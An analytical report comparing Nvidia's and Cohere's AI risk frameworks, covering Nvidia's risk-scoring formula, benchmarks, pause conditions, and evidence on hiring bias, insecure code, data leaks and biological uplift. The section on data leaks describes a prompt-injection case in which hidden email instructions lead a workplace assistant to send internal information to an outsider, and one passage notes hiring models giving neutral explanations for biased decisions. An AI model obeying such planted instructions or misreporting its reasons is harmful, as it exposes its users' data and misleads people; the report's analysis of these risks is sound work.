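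Ordinary safeguards do not lower a product's category. The module that detects objects for a self-driving vehicle stays in category 3 even with perfect perception and backup systems. However, restricting a product's use can lower its category. Nvidia may move a model from category 5 to category 4 if it tests the model under well-defined conditions and then uses technical means to restrict it to those conditions. Approval then passes from the committee to the head of the business unit, who may have a commercial interest in the release. This is reasonable as long as the restriction holds, but that is hard to ensure for an open-weight model because anyone can modify it.

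### Four hazards for frontier models

Nvidia keeps a repository of hazards to help its teams identify what could go wrong with a product. The repository draws on consultations, market data and public databases of AI incidents, so it mostly reflects harms that people have already seen or expected. Simkin and colleagues consider this approach suitable for a model with known capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, they say, Nvidia also needs to consider "speculative risks that may or may not be present in the model".

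This is almost the reverse of Cohere's statement that it does not focus on speculative risks. Nvidia says it will test frontier models against extreme but plausible scenarios, and it names four hazards that such models may present:

- cyber offence, such as using AI to find or exploit vulnerabilities in systems
- CBRN risks, such as AI that enables the development and use of weapons of mass destruction
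- persuasion and manipulation, including influence operations, disinformation and the erosion of democratic values
- discrimination at scale, meaning bias and unlawful discrimination enabled by AI systems

The first three hazards on Nvidia's list broadly match risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. The Code's only other compulsory risk, loss of control, is not on the list. Nvidia does treat autonomy as a source of risk in its preliminary assessment, and it suggests restricting functions such as setting new sub-goals or carrying out long tasks. But it does not name a hazard in which a model evades or resists the people responsible for it.

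Nvidia's framework also covers a narrower range of ordinary harms than Cohere's. The four hazards do not include insecure code or privacy leaks. Disinformation appears as part of large-scale persuasion, and discrimination has to occur "at scale", although Nvidia does not say how many people that is. A single unfair hiring decision would presumably not qualify, but a widely used model that repeated the same bias across many employers might.

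### The formula

Nvidia measures each hazard by its likelihood, its severity and how easily people can observe it. Severity is the sum of two factors, and so is observability, which gives the following formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Engineers choose one value for each factor:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
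| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detectable 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localized 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

The lowest possible score is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the highest is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

Nvidia has not published scores for CBRN weapons or discrimination, but the table allows a comparison of two hypothetical hazards. Suppose that engineers consider an attack with a biological weapon very improbable and give it the worst value on every other factor:

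1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16

No hazard in the lowest frequency band can score more than this, which is a quarter of the maximum. Now suppose that a hiring model often produces discriminatory results. The harm is intermittent, builds up gradually, comes from a latent fault and is spread evenly across the model's uses:

4 × (1 + 0.5) × (2 + 1) = 18

The discrimination hazard scores higher, but the gap is small and the order could easily change. If the engineers moved the attack from "very low" to "low" probability, its score would double to 32. If they judged the bias hard to detect but not latent, the discrimination hazard's score would fall to 12. Nvidia does not attach numerical probabilities to its frequency bands, so two careful teams could rank these hazards differently.

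The more serious problem is that Nvidia measures severity only by how quickly a hazard appears and how long it lasts, not by how many people it harms or how badly. A fault that causes a robot to kill one worker can get the same score as an attack that kills thousands, because both harms are permanent and may occur instantly. Adding the two time factors also produces odd equivalences. For example, a hazard that appears instantly and soon passes has a severity of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, the same as permanent harm that develops gradually.

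Nvidia lists "localized" under predictability, where it lowers the score. The term doesn't account for the number of people affected, since an attack confined to one city is localized and could still kill many people.

Adding a factor for the number of people affected would not be enough to correct this, because the formula would also need to distinguish a missed job interview from a death. A biased hiring model used by thousands of companies might affect more people than a terrorist attack, but most of them would lose much less. Cohere's table handles this better, even without numbers, by rating child sexual abuse material as more severe than insecure code because of the harm to children.

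Nvidia's formula favours rare hazards in one respect. In an expected-loss calculation, an event a million times rarer than another would get a millionth of the weight for the same harm. Nvidia's formula still gives the least likely hazard a quarter of the weight of the most likely one. But the formula leaves out the size of the harm, and rare catastrophes warrant special attention because they are so large.

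The method makes more sense for the products that Nvidia already had. If a warehouse robot has a fault, engineers want to know whether it is permanent, how quickly it appears and whether anyone would notice it in time. The possible damage may also vary less between faults in one robot than between biased text and a pandemic. Simkin and colleagues write that formal risk assessment is mature in safety and security, and that the challenge is to extend it to other principles so that the risks are directly comparable.

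### The sample score

Nvidia's only published example concerns disinformation. An adversarial prompt (one written to make a model misbehave) causes the model to produce false content. The hazard starts with a score of 49. Engineers block toxic prompts to reduce the likelihood, limit the rate of requests to slow the onset, and add a hidden watermark to make the output easier to detect. The residual risk after these three controls is 5.

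The published values cannot produce a score of 49. The sum in each bracket can only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. With a frequency of 3, the highest possible score is 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. With a frequency of 4, the scores closest to 49 are 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The figure may be a misprint or a placeholder, since Nvidia calls the example a template. Readers are left without a worked score they can reproduce, though this does not show that Nvidia miscalculates real assessments.

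A residual risk of 5 is possible. Starting from the nearest available score, 48, the three controls could have this effect:

| | Frequency | Duration + speed of onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 4 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 1 | 48 |
| After controls | 1 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 5 |

One other combination of values leads from 48 to 5 using only these controls, and it too requires the frequency to fall from high to very low. That is a lot to expect from a filter for toxic prompts, because someone who wants disinformation can ask for a persuasive news article without writing anything toxic.

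Engineers can use the formula to see which part of a risk each control reduces. Nvidia suggests filters on inputs and outputs to make a hazard less frequent, limits on a model's use to make it more predictable, and incident procedures to shorten it. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends keeping a person involved, which gives people more time to intervene.

However, Nvidia does not require particular safeguards for particular hazards, which Simkin and colleagues consider infeasible because the company has so many different models. Engineering teams choose their own controls, and riskier models get more oversight. A control may also lower a score without reducing the harm much. For example, a watermark can help readers recognise machine-written propaganda. A watermark on instructions for making a pathogen might help investigators trace the model, but it would not protect anyone from the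 pathogen.

### What Nvidia does with the scores

Simkin and colleagues present the scores as a way to compare risks across models and types of harm. They consider this far more valuable than knowing the exact quantity of an individual risk, which they write "does not provide much insight". Engineers can use the comparisons to make better-informed trade-offs when reducing one risk increases another.

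This is a fair answer to the complaint that the numbers are crude, but not to the problem with severity, which distorts the comparison. An engineer who used the scores to choose between the two hypothetical hazards above would see discrimination as slightly more urgent than a biological attack. The scores are more useful for comparing similar harms, such as two kinds of bias in the same product.

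The committee is a better safeguard against a misleading score. Every product that remains in category 5 needs the committee's approval, whether its highest hazard score is 16 or 64. Members can consider deaths and irreversible damage, which the formula leaves out, and they can refuse a release. But Nvidia does not say who sits on the committee or when it should refuse.

Nvidia also says that a product's category is related to the "maximum permissible harm", but does not state the maximum for any category. It has not published a score on the 64-point scale that would prevent a release, so the formula does not provide the kind of threshold that the Seoul signatories promised to set.

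### Benchmarks and other tests

Nvidia promises comprehensive testing for systemic risks before a public release. It names several public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks, and describes what each could test:

| Risk | Benchmarks | How Nvidia describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | BBQ, BOLD | Available now |
| False or misleading content | TruthfulQA, FEVER, GLUE | Available now |
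| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP | Available now, as a proxy |
| Malicious code | MBPP | Would need adaptation |
| Toxic compounds | MoleculeNet | Could be repurposed |
| Unexpected capabilities | ARC | Could be adapted |

Ordinary harms are easier to test with these tools. An engineer could run BBQ or BOLD, which Cohere also uses, to directly measure bias on the test's examples. For weapons, the closest ready-made test is WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge in language models and how well developers can remove it. A high score would be a warning, but would not show how much more the model helped someone than an internet search would. For cyber offence, Nvidia names only a general programming test that someone would have to adapt.

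Simkin and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They write that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks, that benchmarks become outdated, and that a standard test may miss dangers specific to one scenario. Nvidia therefore also uses red-teaming. Its highest priority before releasing a model is a scan with Garak, a public tool that tries known techniques for exploiting language models.

Garak can try many more attacks than people could by hand, but it is better suited to finding out whether a user can get past a model's defences than to measuring what the model could then help that user do. One model might be easy to trick but know little about pathogens, while another might resist most attacks but give expert help when one succeeds. A test of catastrophic risk therefore has to examine both the model's defences and its abilities.

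Nvidia also plans to vary the precision of its tests to save computing power. While a model is changing quickly, engineers might accept 50% confidence in an assessment, which is enough to see general trends. For results in a model card, the document that describes a model's performance and limits, they would aim for 95 to 99%. Even a precise result on a proxy test can be a poor guide to whether a model is dangerous.

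Nvidia sets no pass mark for any of these tests. In December 2025, METR listed seven companies that plan to draw out a model's full abilities and nine with concrete timetables for testing, and Nvidia was on neither list.

### When Nvidia would pause

Nvidia says its approach to governance relies on detecting risks early and on "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It does not say when a pause would be necessary. It also says separate risk teams have the authority to intervene in development schedules and product launches. These teams could stop a dangerous model, but the framework sets no test result at which they must do so.

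Some of Nvidia's other measures are more definite. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, the company says it will at first put rigorous security in place and let only essential staff access the weights. It also plans to stop users of its fine-tuning service from retraining frontier models without safeguards, since such training could teach a model dangerous tasks or make it refuse fewer requests.

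After a release, Nvidia could reduce access, return to an earlier version or, as a last resort, remove the model from the market and delete it. These options work best for models that Nvidia runs on its own servers, because it cannot delete copies of weights that people have already downloaded. The most important time to halt an open-weight model is therefore before its release.

METR counted the pause sentence as a condition for halting development, but did not list Nvidia among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. Even the first classification is generous. Microsoft, in the same group, says it will pause if it identifies a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, which is broad but gives outsiders more to hold the company to than Nvidia's "when necessary".

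### The first version and the August 2025 text

The current version of Nvidia's framework is marked as applicable from August 2025. The first version probably appeared in late February or March 2025, after the Paris summit that served as the deadline. An early copy of METR's policy index included xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, but still listed Nvidia among the signatories without a framework. By March, METR had described Nvidia's framework in a comparison of company policies.

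The August text may differ little from the version METR described in March. METR listed the same four hazards then and quoted two passages, on access to weights and on fine-tuning, that appear word for word in the August text. Every dated work that Simkin and colleagues cite is from 2024 or earlier. A later, undated copy of METR's index lists Nvidia's framework but no update to it.

In March, METR found no conditions for halting development or deployment in Nvidia's policy, and did not list the company under accountability. By December, METR listed Nvidia under both accountability and halting development. Nvidia may have added the relevant passages in its August 2025 version, or METR may have reinterpreted existing text. Nvidia has promised to review and update the framework regularly, but no later version seems to have appeared.

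### Which models count as frontier models

The strictest parts of Nvidia's framework, including the tests against extreme scenarios and the initial limits on access to weights, apply to frontier models. Nvidia defines a frontier model as a highly capable, general-purpose model that "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced" existing models.

The Seoul signatories used similar words, but they included models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Nvidia omits "match". If Nvidia's best model equalled another company's leading model, it would be a frontier model under the Seoul definition but not under Nvidia's.

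Taken literally, Nvidia's definition of a frontier model excludes every finished model, because a finished model is one of the existing models and cannot exceed its own capabilities. Nvidia presumably means a model more capable than all earlier ones. Even on that reading, only a developer that had just taken the lead would have a frontier model.

This is a poor way to decide which models need tests for catastrophic risk, because a model's ability to help with a weapon does not depend on its rank. If the leading model could guide a novice through most of the work, a model slightly behind it might be able to do the same. A developer that tests only the leading model would miss that risk.

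Simkin and colleagues say that Nvidia was not developing frontier models at the time. Under the company's definition, this means only that it was not building a model to surpass all others, so readers can't infer from it whether Nvidia's existing models, such as its Nemotron language models, had dangerous abilities. Nvidia says it can use the framework to identify emerging capabilities in its advanced models, but that is weaker than a promise to test each one.

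Nvidia uses a broader description in the preliminary assessment. It associates category 5 with frontier models and bases the category on undefined capabilities or a high level of autonomy, without comparing the product to other companies' models. A general-purpose model that trails the leading models could therefore need the committee's approval but fall outside the definition that governs the extreme-scenario tests.

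Nvidia could resolve this by applying the frontier tests to every general-purpose model in category 5. It would not have to remove discrimination from the framework or change the formula. It already plans to record its risk evaluation results in model cards, so customers and researchers could check whether it had run the tests.

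## Evidence of ordinary harms from AI in business use

Cohere chose its risks on the view that business customers are more likely to encounter biased or faulty output than to encounter someone using a model to build a weapon. Nvidia covers both kinds of risk, but its formula also gives more weight to frequent harms. Researchers have measured hiring discrimination and insecure code in large experiments, while the evidence for leaks of company data is mostly individual cases.

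### Hiring discrimination

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave the same test to 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real American postings for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

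Only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers reveal a bias. With GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, the White applicant alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black applicant alone in 443. The gap in callback rates was therefore:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants

Human recruiters showed a similarly sized gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

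Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Similarly, in the gender test, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial stage, but they tested only one model from 2023, so they cannot say much about that generation as a whole.

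A gap in either direction is discrimination. A gap of two percentage points is easy to overlook because it makes little difference to one applicant's chances. But if a company screened 10,000 applicants from each group, one group would get about 200 more interviews.

The models in this test saw only a job's title, employer, location and date. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps when they made the task more like real recruitment. They added descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, models that had shown little bias in a simpler test selected candidates for interview at rates that differed by up to 12% between some groups, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Every prompt included a warning against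 discrimination.

Removing names did not solve the problem, because models also inferred race from details such as membership of a college's alumni network. Asking for reasons did not solve it either, because the models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions. Researchers have seen instructions fail to remove bias outside the West too. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a preference for women across five models that assessed Japanese-style résumés, and the preference persisted when the prompt told the models to disregard name and gender.

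Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap by locating the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to race and gender, and neutralising them while the model ran. This usually brought the gap below 1% and always below 2.5%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer or a customer running open weights could apply it, but a customer who only sends requests to an API could not.

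*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) also found disadvantages for racial groups, using impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a system favours one group by the rate for the most favoured group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored about 0.77 for race, and the lowest ratio for race and gender combined was 0.62. Differences in applicants' qualifications can lower an impact ratio, an explanation that tests with paired profiles rule out. The paper recommends a purpose-built screening product over general models, so its comparison needs independent confirmation.

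Together, these experiments support Cohere's decision to rate discrimination in hiring as a likely harm. They give less support to a general claim about who is harmed, because the direction of the bias changes with the model, the prompt and the method. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks tested a model from Cohere or Nvidia. Both also asked models for a decision, whereas Cohere's own example is a model that summarises résumés for a manager. A summary could bias the manager's decision without recommending one, and a callback test would not detect that.

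### The Workday lawsuit

It is harder to establish that screening software has harmed real applicants. The leading attempt is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit against an American company whose personnel software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who sued in 2023, says that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his age, race and disabilities. Duffy (2025) reported in *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech* that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

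In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she let most of the expanded complaint proceed. According to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, the parts she let proceed include a claim that the software filters people out through proxies, such as gaps in employment that may reflect illness or disability.

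The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, so they are trying to show that the tools produce significantly worse outcomes for protected groups. They do not necessarily have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, as the law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of applicants that could number in the millions.

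Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to dissolve the age group. It argues that each customer configures the tools differently, that employers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two more arguments from the filings. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

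These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear them on 9 March 2027. She had not ruled on dissolving the group when Infobae published *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), two days after the filings. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated. The case is good evidence that a supplier of hiring software faces a serious legal risk, which matters to Cohere and its customers. The disputed features match and rank applications, and Workday says two different companies built them, so the case is weak evidence about language models.

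### Insecure code

The largest comparison of human and machine code is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* by Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026). They collected 787,562 functions, or short units of code, that people had written in Python, Java and C for public projects. They then gave the written description of each function to coding models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and had each model write its own version. Every machine-written function had a human counterpart with the same purpose, so neither side had riskier tasks than the other.

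The models' code and the human code were both scanned with tools that look for known patterns of weakness without running the program. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than human code, and more severe ones. In C, human code had more of the high-severity findings. C makes programmers manage memory by hand, which often causes serious flaws, and the models made fewer memory mistakes.

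The models' functions were also only about half as long as those written by people. Improta and colleagues think this is because the models left out work that people had done, such as handling errors and unusual cases and checking inputs. Missing input checks are a typical cause of vulnerabilities, so a short function that passes its tests may still be unsafe.

Security flaws did not always accompany other faults. In Python, 39% of the functions written by OpenAI's model had at least one quality defect, compared with 55% of those written by humans. Nearly half of the defects in the human code violated a single convention about access to internal parts of a program, which experienced developers often break on purpose. A company that adopts a coding assistant could therefore see fewer quality warnings while its code becomes less secure.

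The problem persisted in a newer model. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, which came out after their main study, 600 tasks from a benchmark of especially error-prone functions, and about a third of its answers had a security finding. The researchers selected the tasks for their difficulty, so this result is not an estimate for ordinary work.

The rate is lower in published code. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, examined files on the code-sharing site GitHub that credited an AI tool. They found an identifiable weakness in about 12% of the files, with rates of 16 to 19% for Python, about 9% for JavaScript and 3 to 7% for TypeScript. They did not scan human-written files for comparison, and developers who credit an AI tool may differ from those who do not. By contrast, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples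 failed, with no improvement in newer or larger models. Such different rates can all be correct because they depend heavily on which tasks researchers choose and what they count as a failure.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) offers an apparent counterweight: people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample from real projects. But people also wrote much of the code. Suppose AI wrote 10% of a project and introduced 20% of its vulnerabilities. People would be responsible for 80% of the flaws, yet the AI code would be more than twice as risky per line:

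(20 / 10) ÷ (80 / 90) = 2.25

Without the share of code that each side wrote, the 75% figure cannot settle which is safer.

These results are consistent with Cohere's rating of insecure code as medium to high in likelihood. Most of the findings come from automated scanners, however, which flag flaws in code rather than actual break-ins. An attacker has to be able to reach the flaw, and a reviewer may catch it first. The experiments measure how often models write vulnerable code, which is only one factor in how often customers are harmed.

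### Leaks of company data

Workplace assistants can expose data in two ways. Staff may give confidential material to an outside service, as Samsung engineers did in 2023 when they pasted source code into ChatGPT. An attacker may also get an assistant to release internal company material that it can access.

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed an example of the second kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If the assistant later used that email to answer the employee's question, it could follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

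Running Cohere's models on a customer's own servers prevents the kind of exposure Samsung had, since the material never leaves the company, but it does much less against hidden instructions. An assistant on a private server still reads emails from strangers, and if it can also send messages or open web links, it has a way to pass information out. Cohere includes prompt injection among the threats to its systems, but neither its harm table nor Nvidia's list of four frontier hazards includes data leaks, one of the most obvious dangers for a business customer.

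### What incident databases can show

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect accounts of harm from AI, largely from news reports. Nvidia draws on databases of this kind for its repository of hazards, and Cohere's preference for risks that people have observed points to the same sort of record. An entry can establish that a harm is possible and how it came about. A series of similar entries can show that it keeps happening. What nobody can calculate from them is a rate, which would require two numbers:

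rate of harm = number of harmful events / number of uses

The top number is incomplete, and some harms are more likely to be missing from it than others. A customer can easily photograph and share a chatbot's embarrassing answer, but a rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective* suggest that few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring partly because many applicants do not know that employers use such software. Even applicants who knew would struggle to detect bias. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, the model most biased against Black applicants, both people in a pair got the same answer 94% of the time. A company that discovers a data leak may also have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

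Entries also differ in how many people they cover. A database could count the Workday case, which more than 15,000 people have joined, as one incident, the same as a single wrong answer about a refund.

No public source records how many résumés, code functions or customer questions language models process in a year, so the rate of harm can't be calculated from the number of reports. If reports of biased hiring tools double, the tools may have become worse, employers may have used them twice as often, or journalists may have become more interested.

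The absence of recorded catastrophes is also weak evidence that their probability is low. Suppose that four years of widespread use pass without a mass-casualty attack in which a language model played an essential part. If such attacks occurred at random at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4*r*), which falls to 5% only when *r* reaches about 0.75. By the usual statistical standard, the empty record would therefore rule out only average rates above about three attacks every four years.

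Most people would put the rate far lower, based on other evidence such as how hard it is to produce and spread a pathogen. The record adds little to that evidence, and it covers past models, which were less capable than current ones.

The evidence supports a modest version of Cohere's claim. A typical company that uses a language model to screen applicants or write code is much more likely to encounter bias or a security flaw than to have an employee use the model to build a weapon. But this compares only the likelihood of these harms, not their severity.

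### What Cohere and Nvidia publish about these harms

If ordinary harms are the more likely danger, the two companies should be able to show how often their own models cause them. Cohere has published some results of this kind in its *Command R and Command R+ Model Card*, last updated in October 2024. It tested the two 2024 models on BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies, and reported an overall lack of bias and very few toxic answers. The models still wrote more positively about some gender and religious groups than others, and the larger model, Command R+, tended to show slightly less bias.

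BOLD gives a model the start of a passage and scores the tone of what the model writes next, so it doesn't test how the model chooses between people. A model could write politely about every group and still recommend fewer members of one group for interview, the harm in Cohere's own hiring example. A paired-résumé test would come much closer to measuring that harm, and any developer can run one with modest resources, since it needs only made-up profiles and yes-or-no answers.

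In the same card, Cohere advises against using the models on their own for decisions about employment, housing or financial services, and warns that using them to rank CVs can be dangerous because of known biases. This advice is sensible, but each customer still has to find out how large the bias is. The card also lists code as an intended use but reports no security test of the code the models write.

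Even with a better test, Cohere would have to define a decline in bias carefully before it could apply its release rule, which looks for significant regressions from earlier models. A sound rule would measure the size of the gap in either direction. In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-3.5 had a gap of 2.12 points against Black applicants, and the small Llama model had a gap of 3.01 points in their favor. Someone who tracked only the disadvantage to Black applicants would see a change from the first gap to the second as progress, even though the gap grew.

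Nvidia's evidence is more recent and concerns its training data more than its model's behaviour. Nvidia (2026) describes an analysis of samples from several training datasets in the main text of its model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight language model released in August 2026. Depending on the source, between 64% and 99% of the samples did not explicitly mention age, gender or ethnicity. In two collections of documents, explicit mentions of men were more common than those of women, and "White" made up 43 to 44% of mentions of ethnicity. Nvidia recommends that developers consider bias audits and further training on balanced data.

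This disclosure is useful, and many developers disclose less about their data. But only a test of the finished model's output can show how it treats people, because later training can change the biases a model learns from skewed data. GPT-3.5 and its successors probably learned from similar text, yet they had opposite biases after later training. None of the 14 benchmarks in the card's main text tests for bias, although Nvidia's framework names two suitable ones, BBQ and BOLD. The card refers readers to separate tabs for bias, privacy and safety.

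The main text also gives only indirect evidence about the other ordinary harms. For coding, Nvidia reports that the model solved 52% of SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a repair to a program works, not whether it is secure. For false output, the closest measure is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge on which the model scored 17.5, against 26.7 for the larger Nemotron 3 Super. A low score does not show how often a model makes up an answer instead of declining to give one.

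Nvidia's list of training data suggests that its engineers have worked on these problems. The list includes examples of hidden instructions like those in the Copilot case, material on malicious code, and data on abstention, which presumably teaches the model to decline questions it cannot answer. Nvidia also removed training examples in which other models' output promoted nationalistic narratives or the views of particular political groups. A customer would still need test results to know how well these measures reduced harm.

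Such results would be a useful baseline even after developers retrain the model. A developer who then finds a three-point gap in interview rates needs to know whether the gap was there at the start, and could check it against the published results. Nvidia could object that the results would soon go out of date, because it offers this version mainly for developers to train further, which may change how the model behaves. It tells them to test with data from their own use.

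## Have tests since 2025 answered Cohere's doubts about catastrophic risk?

In February 2025, Cohere called the research on catastrophic risks immature, complaining that studies of biological risk considered only access to information and did not systematically compare language models with the internet. Researchers have since run a large laboratory trial with an internet-only group, compared plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and tested whether models can carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish. The models came from other developers, so the results can show whether the research is still immature, but not whether Cohere's or Nvidia's models are dangerous.

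### The laboratory trial

Most earlier studies asked people to look up information or write a plan. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. The researchers, most of whom worked at the American non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields.

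An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet, including YouTube, but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that stop a model from answering dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help a novice without those filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group.

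Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

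| Measure | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast for the core tasks by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

The first row shows the main measure that Hong and colleagues registered in advance. The models made no significant difference to it, and so few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. Nor did the models make a significant difference to any single task across all participants. Growing cells came closest to significance, with the AI group succeeding about six days sooner. The gap was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is weaker evidence because it excludes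 people who dropped out, possibly for reasons related to the help they were getting.

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that a novice with AI would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical similar task as one without AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included a drop of about a quarter. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, which would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to about 8.7%.

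Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps. For 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. AI seems to have helped people start work and make progress, without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks.

### How far the trial answers Cohere

The trial answers both of Cohere's complaints. The internet-only group provides the missing comparison, and the tasks go beyond finding information to practical laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues had found no evidence linking help from a language model to that stage. The trial also answers Cohere's broader complaint that the research lacked transparency, because Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the participants started, settled how they would analyze the data before they knew who was in which group, and published their code.

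The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models used, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The forum's members had an interest in reassuring results, but they had also told the public that the risk was serious, so it is unclear which way any influence would have pushed the results.

Cohere could still object that the trial does not cover the entire chain from an idea to an attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to find materials or set up equipment. They did each task separately rather than as part of one project, and nobody tried to release anything. But no ethical experiment could cover the whole chain with a real pathogen, so a company that waits for one will never get it. Researchers can at most test more of the steps with harmless substitutes,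 as Hong and colleagues did.

The result partly supports Cohere's suspicion that access to information would translate poorly into practical success, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025. By early 2025, models were beating specialists on written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the trial's researchers. Judging by such scores, the AI group should have done much better, and the forecasters expected it to. According to the post, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

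However, the trial was too small to rule out an effect that would matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean AI raising the true completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The finding of "no significant difference" is compatible with an effect of that size and also with no benefit.

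Why the novices failed also matters, because a more knowledgeable model may not help them much if they lack manual skill. There was some evidence that they did, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But the models also frequently gave wrong advice about which DNA fragments and materials to choose, and novices struggled to notice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that Joe Torres, one of the researchers, described answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

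SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they also found frequent incorrect advice, which suggests that missing hands-on skill was not the only barrier. This makes the trial less reassuring about the future, because developers are trying to reduce wrong answers. The same trial with a more accurate model could have a different result, even if the novices were no more skilled.

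### Newer models and more skilled users

The participants mostly used models current in June 2025. They got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in August, more than halfway through the trial. No team seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, partly because newer systems have specialised biological training and can use additional tools.

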